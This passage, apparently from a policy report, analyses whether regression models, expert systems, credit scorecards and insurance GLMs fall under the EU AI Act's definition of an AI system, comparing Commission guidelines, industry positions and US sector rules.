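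p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ))

Each x is an answer, such as 1 for morning stiffness and 0 for none. Each w is a weight, and b is a constant. The researchers chose the questions. During training, a computer adjusted the weights to fit data from people who had filled in the questionnaire. If the weight for stiffness were 0.7, answering yes would roughly double the odds of disease, because e^0.7 is about 2. After training, the weights stay fixed, and a patient could do the sum by hand.

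Setting the weights seems to fit recital 12's description of deriving a model from data, yet one reading of paragraph 42 excludes regression. Poretschkin and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), the latter in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), both point to a contradiction. Under the recital, the capacity to infer goes beyond basic data processing, but the Commission holds that regression models can infer without going beyond it. To reconcile the two, the Commission uses the idea of inferring "in a narrow manner", which appears in neither the definition nor the recital.

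Paragraph 42 can be read in at least two ways. The first is that it excludes regression itself. *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported it that way on the day of publication. The Data Protection Report lawyers thought regression methods could fall outside the definition and that this could be "hugely impactful", because insurers and lenders commonly use regression to judge customers. The second reading is that the paragraph excludes only tools that make regression run faster. Villalobos-Quesada thinks this is probably what the Commission meant.

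The grammar of the Commission's sentence supports the second reading, because regression appears as an example of an established method and the sentence excludes systems that speed up such methods. The reason the Commission then gives supports the other reading, since "models" that can infer sounds like a reference to regression.

ICCL has the better argument for keeping regression within the Act. It relies on paragraph 45, where the Commission contrasts improving a system's computing performance with adjusting its decision-making model. A program that uses regression to judge who qualifies for public benefits is adjusting a decision-making model, so ICCL concludes that the Act covers it. Poretschkin adds that training a regression model is a mathematical optimisation, since it minimises a measure of error, but so is training any other machine learning model. An exclusion for optimisation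 that covered regression for this reason would also cover neural networks.

Villalobos-Quesada reaches no firm answer about SPIDeRR. She finds inference and some autonomy during development, but little or none of either once the tool is in use. She sees a case for giving more weight to the use phase, since the Act regulates products on the market, but recognises that this is hard to reconcile with the Commission's view that a feature need not be present in both phases. If the Commission is right that "infers how to" refers to building, SPIDeRR's trained weights should be enough to meet the inference requirement. Its lack of adaptiveness should not count against coverage.

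The Commission also treats use "in consolidated manner for many years" as a sign that a system does only basic data processing. ICCL calls this reasoning bizarre and says that age should be irrelevant. The Data Protection Report lawyers suggest that age may matter because the Act is aimed at new technologies whose risks nobody fully understands yet. But familiar methods can do serious harm. Meinel, Baum and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI systems?*, treat COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether an offender will commit another crime, as a borderline case under the definition, and argue that technically simple software can still produce high-risk outcomes. An age test would also shrink what the law covers over time, as today's neural networks become old.

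### Excluding software by its performance

In paragraph 49, the Commission leaves out every system "whose performance can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule", even if the system technically uses machine learning. Villalobos-Quesada notes that the Commission gives no threshold for comparing a system's performance with that of a basic rule.

Read literally, the paragraph has odd results. The same neural network could be an AI system in one town, where it forecasts demand better than a simple average, and fall outside the law in another, where it does no better. A hiring tool that predicted job performance no better than a crude rule would be exempt because it worked badly, although it could still keep people from getting jobs. A company would also have to build a simple model for comparison and choose a measure of accuracy before it knew whether the law applied.

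Most of this harm disappears if the paragraph covers only software that computes an average or something equally trivial. Nearly all the Commission's examples are averages, such as the mean time to resolve a customer's complaint. But the Commission chose to write about the software's performance, when it could have described its method.

The White House budget office's 2025 memo takes nearly the opposite approach. It tells federal agencies to count even very simple software as AI if it learns from data.

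### Expert systems and chess programs

Software that people write entirely by hand is the hardest to classify. In paragraph 39, the Commission counts expert systems as AI and gives early medical diagnosis programs as an example. These programs store rules from specialists, for instance that a certain pair of symptoms suggests a certain infection. A separate component, the inference engine, chains the rules together when someone enters a new patient's symptoms. It can reach a conclusion that no specialist wrote down for that patient.

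In paragraph 48, the Commission excludes a chess program that uses minimax. The program looks several moves ahead and scores each resulting position with a formula. In the classical design, people write this formula. The program then picks the move that leaves it best off if the opponent always chooses the best reply. It too reaches results that nobody wrote down in advance.

The Commission says that heuristic programs do not learn from data and may lack adaptability. Expert systems do not learn from data either, and adaptiveness is optional under the Act. The guidelines are inconsistent in other places as well:

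- Paragraph 39 lists "search and optimisation methods" among the included techniques, although minimax is a search method.
- Paragraph 39 also treats sorting, searching and matching as ways in which a system can "reason", but paragraph 46 excludes a database system that sorts or filters records.
- Paragraph 55 mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how they differ from the medical expert systems in paragraph 39.

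The EU has also moved away from the OECD here, since the OECD counts the chess computer Deep Blue as an AI system.

The Data Protection Report lawyers suspect that the Commission means to exclude basic rules and include complex ones, whoever wrote them, but they find no line between the two. A more principled test would be whether people wrote down the result for every kind of case, or wrote only facts and rules from which the program works out results. That test would exclude simple scripts and include expert systems, as recital 12 seems to intend. It would also include the chess program, so the Commission would have to drop it as an example of excluded software.

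Meinel and colleagues are more worried about avoidance. Some rule-based systems contain results from statistical or machine learning methods, and excluding them would reward companies for packaging their software that way. A company could train a model on past job applicants, read off the cut-off scores the model learned, and put them into an ordinary program as fixed rules. The recital offers some protection because it excludes only systems whose rules were defined "solely" by people, and these cut-offs came from data. But an inspector who saw only the finished program might not be able to tell where the cut-offs came from.

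They propose moving the focus from technical complexity to what they call "limited controllability". That seems closer to the reasons for regulating AI, but courts and companies would face a new argument about how much control is too little.

### The trouble with the verb itself

Mitchell, in the collection by Custis and colleagues, blames part of the confusion on the word "infers". Outside machine learning, she writes, people use it to mean thinking, judging or holding opinions, so a legal definition that relies on it encourages readers to believe that software has a mind. She suggests defining the word without words for mental activity.

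Her criticism of the OECD text also applies to the EU's. The recital refers to deriving models or algorithms from data, which an engineer can check, but its later phrase, "learning, reasoning or modelling", brings back the comparison with human thought. The Commission puts "reason" in quotation marks when it describes expert systems, which suggests that it was uneasy about the word too.

Poretschkin proposes a plainer formulation, under which a system can infer when data at least partly determines how it turns inputs into outputs and people have not fully specified this in advance. The formulation avoids referring to minds, but it fits only systems that learn from data and, as Poretschkin acknowledges, does not address the logic- and knowledge-based approaches that recital 12 also includes. It also does not specify how much influence data must have, so simple credit models remain disputed.

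Mitchell also points out that a product such as ChatGPT can combine its model with hand-written rules and ordinary algorithms, so it is unclear what is supposed to infer. For the EU, Poretschkin proposes looking at the whole process of building and running the system, because a learned component can shape the result even when the final step is simple.

### The defence of a flexible text

The guidelines have a reasonable defence. The EU's legislators wanted a definition that leaves room for rapid technical change, and said so in recital 12. The Commission warns against applying the definition mechanically and says that no exhaustive list is possible. Its guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A bad example is also easier to correct in guidance than in a statute. In *What do stakeholders think about the EU AI Act?*, Tom Whittaker of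 the law firm Burges Salmon expects the text to evolve with practical experience and new uses.

The Linklaters lawyers call the guidelines opaque but accept that some grey area was inevitable. They note that copyright law has never fixed the boundary between an idea and its expression.

But the Commission has been slow to use this flexibility. ICCL criticised paragraphs 42 and 49 on 7 February 2025, and the sentences it quoted are still in the July version. Villalobos-Quesada was still using that version in her September 2026 paper.

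Legal certainty is also a goal of the same recital, but Villalobos-Quesada thinks the EU gave up too much of it for flexibility. She says her research group has seen people interpret the definition too cautiously, and she cites a Dutch organisation that advises others to "err on the side of caution". Companies and hospitals may then do the paperwork for simple statistical tools that the law does not cover. She also fears that authorities in different countries will interpret the definition differently, so the same product would be subject to legal duties in one country but not in another.

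The Data Protection Report lawyers suggest checking first whether the Act bans or regulates the intended use and, only if it does, asking whether the software is an AI system. They doubt that relying on a disputed exclusion is wise, because the Act allows fines of up to 7% of worldwide annual turnover for banned practices and up to 3% for breaches of the high-risk duties. Word processors and spreadsheet editors without AI features are among the few products they would rule out at the start.

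### Four of the test systems

The public chatbot is clearly an AI system, since the Commission's examples of machine learning include language models that learn to predict the next piece of text. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the Act's duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI has applied since 2 August 2026.

The hiring ranker is almost certainly an AI system too, since it learned from past applications. The Commission uses a recruitment tool to explain what a recommendation is, and notes that the recommendation becomes a decision if software applies it automatically. The high-risk duties for such tools start on 2 December 2027, according to Mills. A vendor could still cite paragraph 42 or 49 of the guidelines to argue that its ranker is only a logistic regression or does no better than a basic rule. The guidelines leave room for that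 argument, but it would be weak because the ranker derived its model from data.

The sales spreadsheet is outside the definition because the Commission excludes both ordinary spreadsheet software and store forecasts based on averages. If the shop owner replaced the average with a fitted trend line, the spreadsheet would be using linear regression, and the dispute over paragraph 42 would in theory apply to it. The outcome of that dispute would make no practical difference to the shop, because the Act does not regulate sales forecasts.

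The benefits engine is the difficult case because the Act lists decisions about eligibility for essential public benefits as high-risk. If officials wrote the rules as a fixed sequence of conditions, such as an income limit followed by a residence check, the software would probably fall outside the Act under recital 12. If a contractor stored the same rules in a knowledge base and added an inference engine to apply them, the Act would probably cover it, given how the Commission treats expert systems. Claimants would get the same answer from both versions, but the agency, which chooses the design, would face the high-risk duties only for the second.

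## Credit scoring as a test of the line

The EU's AI Act treats credit scoring as a high-risk use, but many lenders score applicants with logistic regression, which the European Commission's guidelines may exclude from the definition of an AI system. From 2 December 2027, the Act's high-risk duties will apply to a scoring tool for ordinary loans only if it meets that definition.

### Which credit tools the Act lists

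Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes AI systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) define creditworthiness as a person's ability and willingness to pay what they owe, and a credit score as a number, ranking or label that represents it. The rule also covers an agency that passes its scores to other companies, such as mortgage lenders or phone operators.

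Software whose main purpose is to detect fraud falls outside the high-risk credit-scoring category, as does software that only sets an interest rate. A single system that both assesses a borrower and sets the rate is high-risk. The Commission also excludes tools used only for leisure loans, premium credit cards or margin trading, because it does not regard these as essential services. The provider must show the authorities that its tool has no other purpose.

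The Act exempts some Annex III systems that perform only a minor task, such as sorting documents. That exemption never applies to profiling, the automated evaluation of a person from their personal data, and scoring a borrower is profiling. So a system that scores applicants for ordinary loans or mortgages can avoid the Act's high-risk rules almost only by falling outside the definition of an AI system. The general part of the same draft, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), treats whether a system meets that definition as the first question and notes that not every automated decision-making system does. The chapter on credit scoring does not discuss regression.

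### How lenders build a scorecard

A scorecard is a table of points. Software or a clerk looks up the points for each of the applicant's answers, adds them and compares the total with a cut-off. In their Fraunhofer paper on inference, Poretschkin and Naeven describe how lenders usually build a scorecard.

The lender first decides what counts as a default, for example a payment more than 90 days late, and cleans its records of past loans. It then cuts each numerical variable, such as income, into ranges. This step is called binning. Analysts can choose the cut points themselves or leave the choice to a decision tree, an algorithm that tries many possible cuts and keeps the one that best separates defaulters from people who repaid. The tree measures how mixed a group of borrowers is by its entropy:

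H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the share of each kind of borrower in the group. Entropy is zero when everyone in the group repaid and highest when half did. The tree makes the cut that lowers entropy most, then repeats this within each part until it reaches a limit, such as a minimum number of borrowers per bin.

Each bin then gets a weight of evidence (WoE):

WoE = ln(share of all repayers who are in the bin ÷ share of all defaulters who are in the bin)

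In the data that Poretschkin and Naeven used, a bin for monthly incomes up to 2,692 held 13.1% of the repayers and 17.6% of the defaulters. Its weight of evidence (WoE) is ln(0.131 ÷ 0.176), or about −0.30. A negative value means that defaulters are over-represented in the bin.

The lender replaces every answer in its records with the WoE of its bin and fits a logistic regression, which gives each variable one weight, w. The last step turns the results into round numbers. Poretschkin and Naeven chose a scale on which 20 extra points double the odds of repayment:

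points = (20 ÷ ln 2) × w × WoE

On one card, borrowers who had been 30 to 59 days late at least twice had a weight of evidence (WoE) of −1.895 and lost 28 points, which implies a coefficient of about 0.51. Borrowers who had never been late gained 8 points. With all other answers equal, this 36-point gap means that the estimated odds of repaying are about three and a half times as high for borrowers who had never been late.

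Anyone can read the finished table, but it does not show whether a person or a program chose the bins, the variables and the weights.

### Five levels of inference

Poretschkin and Naeven grade systems by how much data shape the way they turn inputs into outputs. They start from a distinction that the statistician Leo Breiman drew in 2001 between models whose form people fix in advance, using data to set the numbers, and models whose logic comes from the data.

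| Level | What the data decide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: fixed mapping | Nothing | A rule that refuses anyone with an income below a set amount |
| 1: parameter fitting | The numbers in a formula that people chose | Logistic regression on variables that analysts picked |
| 2: selection | Which of several ready-made structures to use | A program that picks the variables for a regression |
| 3: construction | The structure itself | A decision tree |
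| 4: learned representations | Also the features in which the system describes its input | A deep neural network |

Level 3 has two parts. At level 3a, people can read the structure that the data produced, as in a decision tree. At level 3b, they cannot write that structure out as rules, as in a method that classifies a new borrower by the most similar past borrowers.

A system has the same level as its highest-graded component. Logistic regression therefore has no fixed level, because the same formula can come at the end of a process that analysts controlled or one that an algorithm controlled.

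The borders between levels are not always sharp. A tree that can cut a scale from 0 to 100 only once, at a whole number, has 99 possible cuts, so choosing one looks like selection from a list. With two cuts there are 4,851 possibilities. With dozens, the list is far too long to search, and the algorithm in effect builds its own structure. Poretschkin and Naeven accept that a tree with only one or two cuts may belong at level 2, so a cap on the number of bins could change a scorecard's grade.

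### Two scorecards from the same records

The test of the framework used two scorecards built from Give Me Some Credit, a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers. The dataset holds ten facts about each person and records whether the person fell more than 90 days behind on a payment. The scorecards left out age and number of dependants for ethical reasons, and were trained on 70% of the records and tested on the other 30%. Both ended in a logistic regression and followed the same good practice for grouping borrowers into bins. Every bin had to hold at least 5% of the borrowers, and the risk had to rise or fall steadily from bin to bin, with a few exceptions.

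For the tree-binned scorecard, a decision tree set the bin boundaries. A program then added variables one at a time, choosing the one that most improved the model's average precision, and stopped when the gain fell below 0.002.

To build the analyst-binned card, the researchers started with bins of equal size, then studied tables of default rates and moved the cut points by hand to make each variable more informative. They kept every variable with an information value of at least 0.02, a measure of how well the variable separates repayers from defaulters.

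| | Tree-binned card | Analyst-binned card |
|---|---|---|
| Bins | Decision tree | Researchers |
| Variables | Program | Researchers |
| Weights | Logistic regression | Logistic regression |
| AUROC | 0.8517 | 0.8502 |
| Average precision | 0.3737 | 0.3602 |
| Level | 3a | 1 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a card ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen repayer. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The difference between the two cards' scores amounts to 15 such pairs of borrowers in every 10,000.

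AUROC can make a model look better than it is when defaults are rare, and only about 6.7% of the training records here were defaults. Average precision is a stricter measure. If a lender refuses applicants one by one, starting with the riskiest, precision is the share of those refused who would have defaulted, and recall is the share of all defaulters refused so far. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Random guessing would score about 0.067 on these data, so both cards do far better than chance, and the tree-binned card is slightly ahead.

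The cards are also similar in content. Both use six variables, five of them the same, and the tree and the researchers produced identical bins for counts of past late payments. The bins differ more for continuous variables such as income, which the tree split into eight ranges and the researchers into five. Individual scores can also differ despite near-equal averages. A borrower who has used 58% of the available credit on cards and similar accounts loses 12 points on the tree-binned card and none on the analyst-binned one.

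Poretschkin and Naeven conclude that a level 3 system can infer in the Act's sense, while the status of a level 1 system is open. A lender could therefore use either card on the same applicants and refuse nearly the same people, but have high-risk duties for only one of the cards.

People can also move a scorecard from one side of the line to the other. The tree gave two neighbouring income bins the same points, and an analyst would probably merge them, which leaves the card at level 3a. If the analyst replaces the tree's cut points with others, the binning no longer depends on the tree and falls to level 0. The highest component decides the card's level, so if a program had picked the variables, the card would still be at level 2 and the lender would have to take over that step as well.

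This grading depends on who made each choice, which is a poor measure of how much the data influenced it. The researchers adjusted their cut points using statistics from the same loan records to get the highest information value they could, and the tree does the same thing faster. Meinel and colleagues' worry that learned cut-offs could be repackaged as fixed rules therefore applies here too, since a lender could run a tree and then "choose" round numbers close to its cut points. Only the development records would reveal this, and the Act requires them only for systems it already covers. Banks usually keep them anyway for their supervisors.

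### Where the threshold could fall

The framework does not define when a system starts to infer in the legal sense. That depends on paragraph 42 of the Commission's guidelines on the definition, which can be read as excluding either regression itself or only tools that speed it up.

If the paragraph excludes regression, the threshold is above level 1, so the Act covers the tree-binned card but not the analyst-binned one. Level 2 remains disputed, because data are used there to choose among structures but not to build one. If fitting weights to past loans counts as deriving a model from data, the threshold is between levels 0 and 1, and the Act covers both cards.

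The lower threshold fits the Act's preamble better, because Recital 12 excludes systems with rules defined "solely" by people, and no person set the weights on either scorecard. The higher threshold fits what much of the industry thought the Commission meant.

Among the eight test systems, the hand-built scorecard is at level 0 because an analyst chose every point value. It falls outside the definition on both readings. It is simpler than the analyst-binned card, whose weights came from a regression. The partly automated scorecard is at level 1 or higher, so whether the definition covers it depends on which steps the program performed.

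The experiment covers only two cards and one dataset, which is smaller than a lender's own records, but the point about legal status does not depend on the size of the data. The researchers' rule that the highest component decides has no basis in the text of the Act. The framework grades only systems that learn from data, so it does not apply to an expert system built from the credit rules of experienced loan officers.

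### What lenders and their supervisors want

Bertuzzi (2025), in *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU's definition of AI system*, reported that Commission departments disagreed about whether the Act should cover logistic regression in credit scoring, and that this delayed publication of the guidelines. Leaseurope, which represents leasing companies, says that it and other financial groups helped move the Commission towards a narrower reading.

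Lenders have since tried to preserve that position. In April 2026, the German Banking Industry Committee's *Key Considerations for the Implementation of the AI Act* (2026) warned that the EU's AI Office might be reconsidering its interpretation. Writing for about 2,500 banks and insurers, the committee argues that a regression has a fixed structure, that anyone can trace its results, and that existing model controls already cover it. In July, AFME, which represents large banks, also asked in its *Stakeholder Consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026) that static logistic regression not count as AI, or at least not as high-risk.

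Both groups attach a condition. AFME describes models that rely on "manually selected variables". The German committee defends "stand-alone" regression but concedes that a regression can belong to an AI system if other methods materially shape the decision, for instance by selecting features without fixed rules. Under the committee's test, the tree-binned card would probably count as AI, since algorithms chose both its bins and its variables. Poretschkin and Naeven describe tree-based binning and stepwise selection as common practice, so the exclusion banks want might cover fewer scorecards than they expect.

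The European Central Bank (2026), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, proposed a different solution in March. It would exclude linear and logistic regression from the high-risk category when lenders use them for credit scoring, unless they form part of a more complex system. It argues that people can explain such models fully through a small, stable set of parameters, so the models lack the "black-box" character that the strict rules address. Stating this policy reason openly is better than stretching the word "infers", but the reason applies equally to the tree-binned card, which is also a readable table of points.

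The ECB also points out that the Act does not treat models that calculate a bank's capital requirements as high-risk. Those models are closely tied to the credit scores, because EU banking law expects them to play an essential part in approving loans. A banking supervisor and an AI authority could therefore examine linked models at different times and give conflicting instructions.

Regression may matter less at the banks that have gone furthest with AI. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops that supervisors held with 13 banks, chosen because they already used AI for credit scoring or fraud detection. These banks mainly used models built from decision trees, which are at level 3a and clearly meet the definition. The supervisors noted that there was "no clarity yet" on logistic regression.

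### Whether a readable model is a safe one

Consumer and rights groups object that a simple model can do as much harm as a complex one. The Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights organisation, opposes any exclusion for linear and logistic regression because of its effects in credit, insurance and welfare, according to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance*. ICCL had already argued that regression used for decisions about people falls within the definition.

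*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) offers evidence for this view. Alcarva trained several models on 20,000 loan applications to a digital lender in southern Europe, without giving them sensitive characteristics such as ethnicity. The logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.734, but its disparate-impact ratio, the approval rate of a marginalised group divided by that of other applicants, was 0.67. That gap alone does not prove unfairness, since groups can differ in how often they repay. But a second measure showed that even among people who did repay, the marginalised group was at a disadvantage, by 16.5 percentage points.

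A neural network was more accurate (AUROC 0.792) and less equal (ratio 0.58). This gives some support to the ECB, but the readable model was already far from equal treatment. Giving some records more weight in training raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered AUROC by 1.1 points on a 100-point scale. These are one lender's data, but they show that a person can understand every number in a scorecard and still miss the pattern it produces across groups.

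The ECB's appeal to existing supervision has a similar gap. Banking supervisors check whether a model predicts losses well enough to keep the bank sound, and a model can do that while refusing too many good borrowers from one group. The ECB acknowledges that supervisors generally will not or cannot pursue breaches of the AI Act, because they have a different mandate.

### What the law requires of a scorecard outside the Act

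A scorecard that does not infer is still subject to other law, most of which applies whatever technique is used. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, restricts decisions made by software alone that significantly affect a person. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, that an automated score is such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The GDPR's rights therefore apply at the scoring stage, as Openlayer, a vendor of AI testing software, advises its customers. They can apply to a hand-built scorecard as well as to a neural network.

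The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules apply from 20 November 2026, gives applicants for ordinary consumer loans new rights. If a lender's assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the applicant can ask for human intervention, an explanation of the assessment and a review of the decision. The directive doesn't cover mortgages. Banks must also follow capital rules and the European Banking Authority's 2020 guidelines on loan origination, under which they should understand their automated credit models and detect and prevent bias in them. Laws against discrimination apply to every lender.

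These rules partly replace the Act's own right to an explanation, which covers people harmed by a decision based on the output of a high-risk AI system. The European consumer organisation BEUC calls that right "a crucial step forward" in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026). An applicant refused a car loan because of an out-of-scope scorecard may get a similar explanation under the directive.

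If a credit-scoring system fell outside the Act, the larger loss would be the duties that apply before anyone is refused credit. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their training data for bias, keep technical documentation and test accuracy. Lenders must assess the effect on fundamental rights. The Act already counts some banking controls towards these duties, so a bank would gain less from an exclusion than a lightly supervised lender or a credit bureau. Lenders whose systems are covered have little time to prepare. IT Finanzmagazin's *Für den Bias-Test im Kreditscoring bleibt nur ein Jahr* (2026) reports that ISACA, an association of IT auditors, is pressing lenders to test for bias now, because retraining a model takes months.

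A scorecard's age can also keep it outside the Act, which covers most systems in service before a cut-off date only if their design later changes significantly. AFME wants routine recalibration not to count as such a change, which would let a bank refit an old scorecard's weights for years without bringing it under the Act.

Privacy and credit law mostly help applicants who have been refused and ask why. The inequality in Alcarva's data appears only when someone compares approvals across thousands of people, and a single applicant has no access to those records.

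## Insurance, medicine and other sector rules

Insurers, device makers, hospitals and employers had legal duties to the people they deal with long before governments defined AI. When lawmakers and regulators added AI rules for these sectors, some used wording like the OECD's and others chose their own terms. The choice affects which products the new rules cover, though older duties often apply to the same products.

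### The insurance commissioners' bulletin

US states regulate insurance, and their regulators coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which writes model texts that each state may adopt. Its model bulletin on insurers' use of AI is dated 4 December 2023 (NAIC, 2023). By 1 May 2026, 24 states and the District of Columbia had adopted it (NAIC, 2026). California, Colorado, New York and Texas have their own insurance rules or guidance.

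The bulletin defines an AI system as a machine-based system that can generate outputs, such as content, recommendations or predictions, for "a given set of objectives". This is close to the OECD's 2019 text, but it omits "human-defined" before "objectives" and adds content to the outputs. The OECD had added the word "infers" to its definition less than four weeks earlier, but the bulletin does not contain it. The bulletin therefore has no equivalent of the EU's distinction between software that infers and software that only follows human-written rules.

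A claims engine that staff have programmed to reject any claim filed more than a year after an accident seems to be an AI system under the bulletin, because it produces decisions for a given objective. The bulletin's expectations apply to "AI Systems", and its definition of that term does not mention human abilities, although an insurer could point to the separate definition of "artificial intelligence", which refers to functions associated with human intelligence, such as reasoning and learning.

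Under the bulletin, insurers should have a written programme for governing AI systems, make senior managers responsible for it, match controls to the possible harm to consumers, and check what vendors supply. State examiners can ask to see the programme and the records of any particular model.

The bulletin is based on older insurance laws. Property and casualty rates must not be "excessive, inadequate, or unfairly discriminatory", whatever method produced them, and laws against unfair claims practices apply "regardless of the tools and methods" an insurer uses. If an insurer persuaded its regulator that the claims engine is not an AI system, it could leave the engine out of the written programme, but it would be just as liable for arbitrarily refusing a claim.

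### Whether a premium formula is AI

The disputed product in insurance is the generalized linear model (GLM), a family of statistical models that includes the logistic regression that lenders use. Actuaries, the specialists who calculate insurance risks, have used GLMs to set premiums for decades. They choose the factors, and a program fits a weight to each one from past claims. In a common version the effects multiply:

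expected cost = e^(b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ) = e^b × e^(w₁x₁) × … × e^(wₙxₙ)

The finished model looks like a table of multipliers. Suppose the base cost, e^b, is $600. A weight of 0.405 for drivers under 25 multiplies the cost by about 1.5, and a weight of −0.105 for cars kept in a garage multiplies it by about 0.9. A driver under 25 who keeps the car in a garage then has an expected cost of about $810.

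The bulletin's definition easily covers a GLM. The NAIC is now writing a questionnaire, the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, to help state examiners find out how insurers use AI. Twelve states have been piloting it since March 2026. One of the most persistent questions has been whether the questionnaire should include GLMs.

NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026) records a July 2026 meeting where regulators and actuaries argued about whether generalized linear models (GLMs) are AI. Gennady Stolyarov, a Nevada regulator, said they are not, because people prescribe the assumptions, structure and input data, so the output follows from human choices. Henry Liu of the Casualty Actuarial Society replied that a GLM could also become less predictable if its developers trained it on a dataset so large that they had to take computational shortcuts. Spencer Sadkin of the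 American Academy of Actuaries said this was the wrong discussion, because academics treat GLMs as machine learning and the distinction makes no difference to the consumer.

Stolyarov does not account for the weights, which come from past claims. Stolyarov's argument supports lighter checks better than exclusion, since a fitted GLM gives the same answer every time and a large language model may not. Liu also doubted that GLMs are as transparent as people think. He said that once a model has more than about a dozen variables and 100,000 training records, anyone can read a coefficient but nobody can explain why it has that value. Sadkin added that a decision tree is entirely transparent because each step goes either left or right. Both points weaken the European Central Bank's argument that regression in credit scoring should be exempt because people can read it.

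The NAIC working group's August draft counts GLMs as AI. It describes them as a machine learning technique and gives them their own column in the count of an insurer's AI models, next to columns for generative models and all other models. An examiner who sees only GLMs on the form can decide to stop there.

The same draft defines an AI model as a component that "learns from data". The hand-written claims engine does not learn, so it would be an AI system with no AI model. The insurer would count it in its total of AI systems but not in any of the columns for models, and might never have to answer the detailed questions about high-risk models for it.

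Insurers have asked for narrower wording. The American Council of Life Insurers' *AI Systems Evaluation Tool 2.0* (2025) proposed leaving out algorithms that make no autonomous decisions, on the ground that "they are not AI applications". The proposal would exclude a risk score that an underwriter consults before refusing someone life insurance, even if a neural network produced the score. The August draft instead covers models that advise a human decision-maker as well as those that decide alone.

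The definition matters more outside pricing. Nathan Houdek, the Wisconsin commissioner who chairs the group, said that regulators already have a robust framework for reviewing GLMs in ratemaking, but that it does not fully address their other uses. Liu said that some companies use AI to train a GLM or another simple formula, which they then use in daily operations. If an insurer used such a formula to pick out claims for fraud investigation, its regulator might first learn of it from the questionnaire.

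### Medical devices and drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can regulate software only if it meets the legal definition of a medical "device", according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. That definition depends largely on what the product is for, such as diagnosing or treating a disease. The FDA defines an "AI-enabled device" only in nonbinding guidance, as a device with one or more AI-enabled software functions.

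An insulin calculator that applies a fixed formula to a patient's blood sugar and next meal is a medical device because it guides treatment. If its maker replaced the formula with a neural network, the calculator would still be a device, although the FDA would want different evidence. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2025) notes that the FDA often chooses not to enforce its rules against simple wellness software, such as an app for logging weight. Adding a small learned model that forecasts next week's weight would make the app an AI system without necessarily changing its purpose.

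The FDA's glossary repeats the federal definition of AI that Congress adopted in 2020, which was based on the OECD's. According to King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance*, the agency replaced "machine learning" with "AI-enabled" in its December 2024 guidance, although it acknowledged that most of the predetermined change control plans it had reviewed involved machine learning.

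A predetermined change control plan describes future changes to a device and how the maker will test them. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, so the maker does not need separate approval for each listed change. For example, the maker of a tool that reads X-rays could plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (Yoo, 2025) dates the FDA's final guidance on these plans to 18 August 2025.

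The FDA had already proposed the same kind of plan for devices without AI in August 2024, as King & Spalding point out, so manufacturers have little reason to call their products AI to get this benefit.

In January 2025, the FDA published draft recommendations on what makers of AI-enabled devices should submit for review. King & Spalding's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on Submission Recommendations for AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) reports that the agency considers the draft most relevant to deep learning and neural networks. A hospital alarm that predicts sepsis with a logistic regression also fits the federal definition of AI, but much of the draft's advice would be of limited use to its maker.

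Another FDA draft from the same month concerns AI that companies use to support claims about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It also uses OECD-type wording, but it rates a model's risk by how much the output influences a decision and how bad a wrong decision would be. In one of the FDA's examples, a model is high-risk because it alone decides which trial participants can go home without hospital monitoring after taking a drug with a life-threatening side effect. The draft does not apply to drug discovery, so it would not cover a neural network that only suggests molecules to study, however complex the network was.

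### Health insurers and employers

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, governs utilization review, in which a health insurer decides whether a treatment is medically necessary before paying for it. The law contains the state's OECD-type definition of AI, but according to Orrick, its duties apply to any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", and breaches can carry criminal penalties. The tool must use the patient's own medical history and circumstances and may not rely solely on group data. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may deny a treatment as medically unnecessary.

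The added words extend the law to a short script that refuses physical therapy after the twelfth visit. The script infers nothing, but it is a software tool, and the patient still loses the treatment. Deleting the definition of AI would leave the law's coverage practically unchanged.

A second California health law, AB 3030, is much narrower. It applies when clinics and hospitals use generative AI to write messages to patients about their clinical information. The message must carry a disclaimer and tell patients how to reach a human, unless a licensed provider has reviewed the text. A program that pastes test results into a fixed letter needs no disclaimer. Limiting the law to generative AI suits its purpose, since such a program cannot invent medical information the way a generative system can.

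Illinois's HB 3773, which amended the state's Human Rights Act from 1 January 2026, uses almost all of the OECD's 2023 wording, including "infers". Employers may not use AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups in hiring, promotion, discipline or dismissal, and may not use postal codes as a proxy for those groups. They must also tell people when they use AI for such decisions. Unlike the Texas act, HB 3773 does not require proof of intent.

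A hiring ranker that learned from past applications is clearly AI under HB 3773. A filter that a recruiter sets to reject every form without the words "forklift licence" probably is not. The employer would have to tell applicants about the ranker but not the filter. Discrimination law applies to any selection method, so the employer could still be liable if the filter screened out far more people from one ethnic group without a good business reason. In Illinois the definition therefore matters mainly for notice, and applicants who do not know about a tool are unlikely to complain about it. New York City's hiring-tool law uses a different trigger.

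### Rules that avoid the term

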